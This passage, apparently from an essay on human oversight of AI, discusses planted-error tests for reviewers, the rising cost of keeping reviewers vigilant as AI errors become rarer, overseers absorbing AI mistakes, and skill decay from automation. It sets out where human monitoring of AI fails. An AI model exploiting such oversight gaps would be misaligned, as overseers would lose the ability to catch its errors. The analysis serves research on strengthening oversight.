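If the pharmacist reviews 100 leaflets a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, each period takes about 48 working days. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require many more errors, about 385 in each period. To compare invented errors with the AI's own, the hospital would need a full set of each.

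Spreading the errors across ten pharmacists would be quicker, but it would measure only the group's average. Showing all ten the same few errors wouldn't help much either, because one unusually easy error could raise everyone's score. Before a leaflet reaches a patient, the hospital also has to remove every planted error that the pharmacist missed.

### The cost of staying alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their work, and Yin and colleagues set out the mathematics.

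Suppose careful review costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort per output and gives a 60% chance of catching an error if there is one. A reviewer who makes no effort catches nothing. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, careful review raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 0.6*p*. The bonus must therefore be at least

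$1 / (0.6*p*).

This bonus is about $17 when one output in ten is wrong, $167 when one in 100 is wrong, and $1,667 when one in 1,000 is wrong. The employer also has to pay it for almost every output, since almost all of them are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated bonuses have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy, although the cost may rise more slowly.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch planted errors instead. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a bonus of about $33 for each one caught makes careful review worthwhile for the reviewer. The average cost is then $1 per output, however rarely the AI fails, plus the cost of creating the errors. The scheme only works if reviewers can't recognise planted errors without checking, and airport screeners can sometimes recognise planted test items. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations,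 not on people.

In this argument, the employer can offer rewards but not impose fines. Fines could make effort worthwhile for less money, but they would punish careful reviewers for errors that anyone might miss. The argument also leaves out professional pride and concern for patients, which probably keep many people checking for longer than pay alone would. Still, doctors in the experiments missed errors even though they had good reason to care.

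According to Wharton's summary, an organisation might respond by delaying its use of better AI, dropping human review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes an earlier model by Athey and colleagues with a similar conclusion, in which workers "fall asleep at the wheel" when an AI makes most of the decisions. Another option is an AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people can concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail.

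Sometimes checking less is the right decision. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so checking everything is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27/600). In the paper's tests, which used AI reviewers rather than people, a single three-minute lookup caught 32% of the planted errors. At that rate, one lookup would be worthwhile if more than about 1.6% of drafts contained an error.

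The calculation depends on knowing the true error rate. When 30% of drafts contained errors, the AI reviewers made about seven fewer lookups per draft if they were told the rate was 3% than if they were told the true rate. Overseers who share the AI's mistakes could also underestimate its error rate.

### Protecting the source of people's knowledge

An overseer who remembered which of their beliefs came from AI would know which ones not to rely on. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a case study of journalism, suggests tracking which text an AI produced so that editors know what to check. Even professional journalists in the study filmed videos without correcting phrases the AI had made up. The suggestion is sensible, but the study did not test it.

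Labels on text also don't record where a person learned something. A pharmacist who reads a dose in an AI summary in March may remember the dose in June but not the source. A hospital could record sources for a few hundred important doses with little effort, but nobody could do this for everything a pharmacist knows. Even a careful record may list a textbook whose author got the claim from AI.

Reference collections that exclude AI-written text would make checks of AI output more independent. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, found that many compare AI output with other online resources. If an AI also wrote those resources, they may repeat the same error. The survey did not test whether a collection without AI-written text would help. A trial could give two groups the same AI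 outputs, let one group search the open web and the other search only the collection, and compare how often each group catches errors and how often it wrongly flags correct output.

The simplest closed collection would contain only works published before AI writing became common. It would be cheap to build but soon out of date, and people who relied on it would reject correct outputs about newer drugs. To add recent works, editors would have to trace each claim to a measurement or another original source, because AI detectors miss too much AI writing. The strongest objection is that human writing contains errors too. Language models learned many of their misconceptions from older texts, and a collection of those texts would confirm them.

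Practice without AI could protect skill and confidence. *The digital scalpel* (2026), a commentary on surgery, argues that training must preserve basic operating skills, and compares surgeons with pilots who rely on autopilot, but it reports no trial. The Turkish mathematics experiment comes closer to testing the idea. Unrestricted use of a chatbot lowered students' exam scores, but the experiment doesn't show how much practice an expert needs to keep an existing skill.

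*The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which the necessary amount of practice rises as AI improves. People learn only from cases where the AI fails, and their skill fades steadily otherwise. To keep their skill constant, they must work on this share of cases themselves:

γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures, and γ is how quickly skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, people must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. Little would be left to automate.

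The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If they learned half as much from each of those cases as from a failure, the shares would be about 15% and 17%, so the required practice would still rise as the AI improved, but only slightly.

Practising without AI on real patients could also harm them. AI support increased cancer detection in the Swedish breast-screening trial, so radiologists working without it might miss cancers they would otherwise have found. Practising on old scans with confirmed diagnoses would avoid this harm and would also show whether unaided skill was declining. The diagnoses should come from biopsies or later examinations, because radiologists would learn the AI's errors if it supplied them.

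An organisation could also employ a few reviewers who had learned the field without AI, and have them recheck a random sample of accepted outputs. If the overseer in the bottom row of the earlier table had accepted 200 outputs, about 17 would be wrong. A reviewer with only independent beliefs would find about 10 of these errors if the gaps in the two people's knowledge were unrelated. The reviewer would also wrongly flag about 11 correct outputs. Someone would have to verify all 21 flagged outputs, but the errors would show how much the regular overseer was missing.

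Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing reviewers taught by AI with reviewers taught independently of it, so the value of independently taught reviewers is untested. Training them could take years, and it would be hard to guarantee that no AI-written text had influenced their teachers or textbooks.

The strongest objection is that people who avoid AI may learn less, especially if good AI tutors are available. In the toy model, how much this matters depends on how often an AI-derived belief repeats the AI's error. Suppose a colleague has beliefs about 60% of outputs, and nine-tenths of those beliefs come from the AI. If AI-derived beliefs repeat the AI's error 80% of the time, an independent reviewer with beliefs about only 17% of outputs would catch as many errors as the colleague. If they repeat it only 20% of the time, the reviewer would need beliefs about 49% of outputs.
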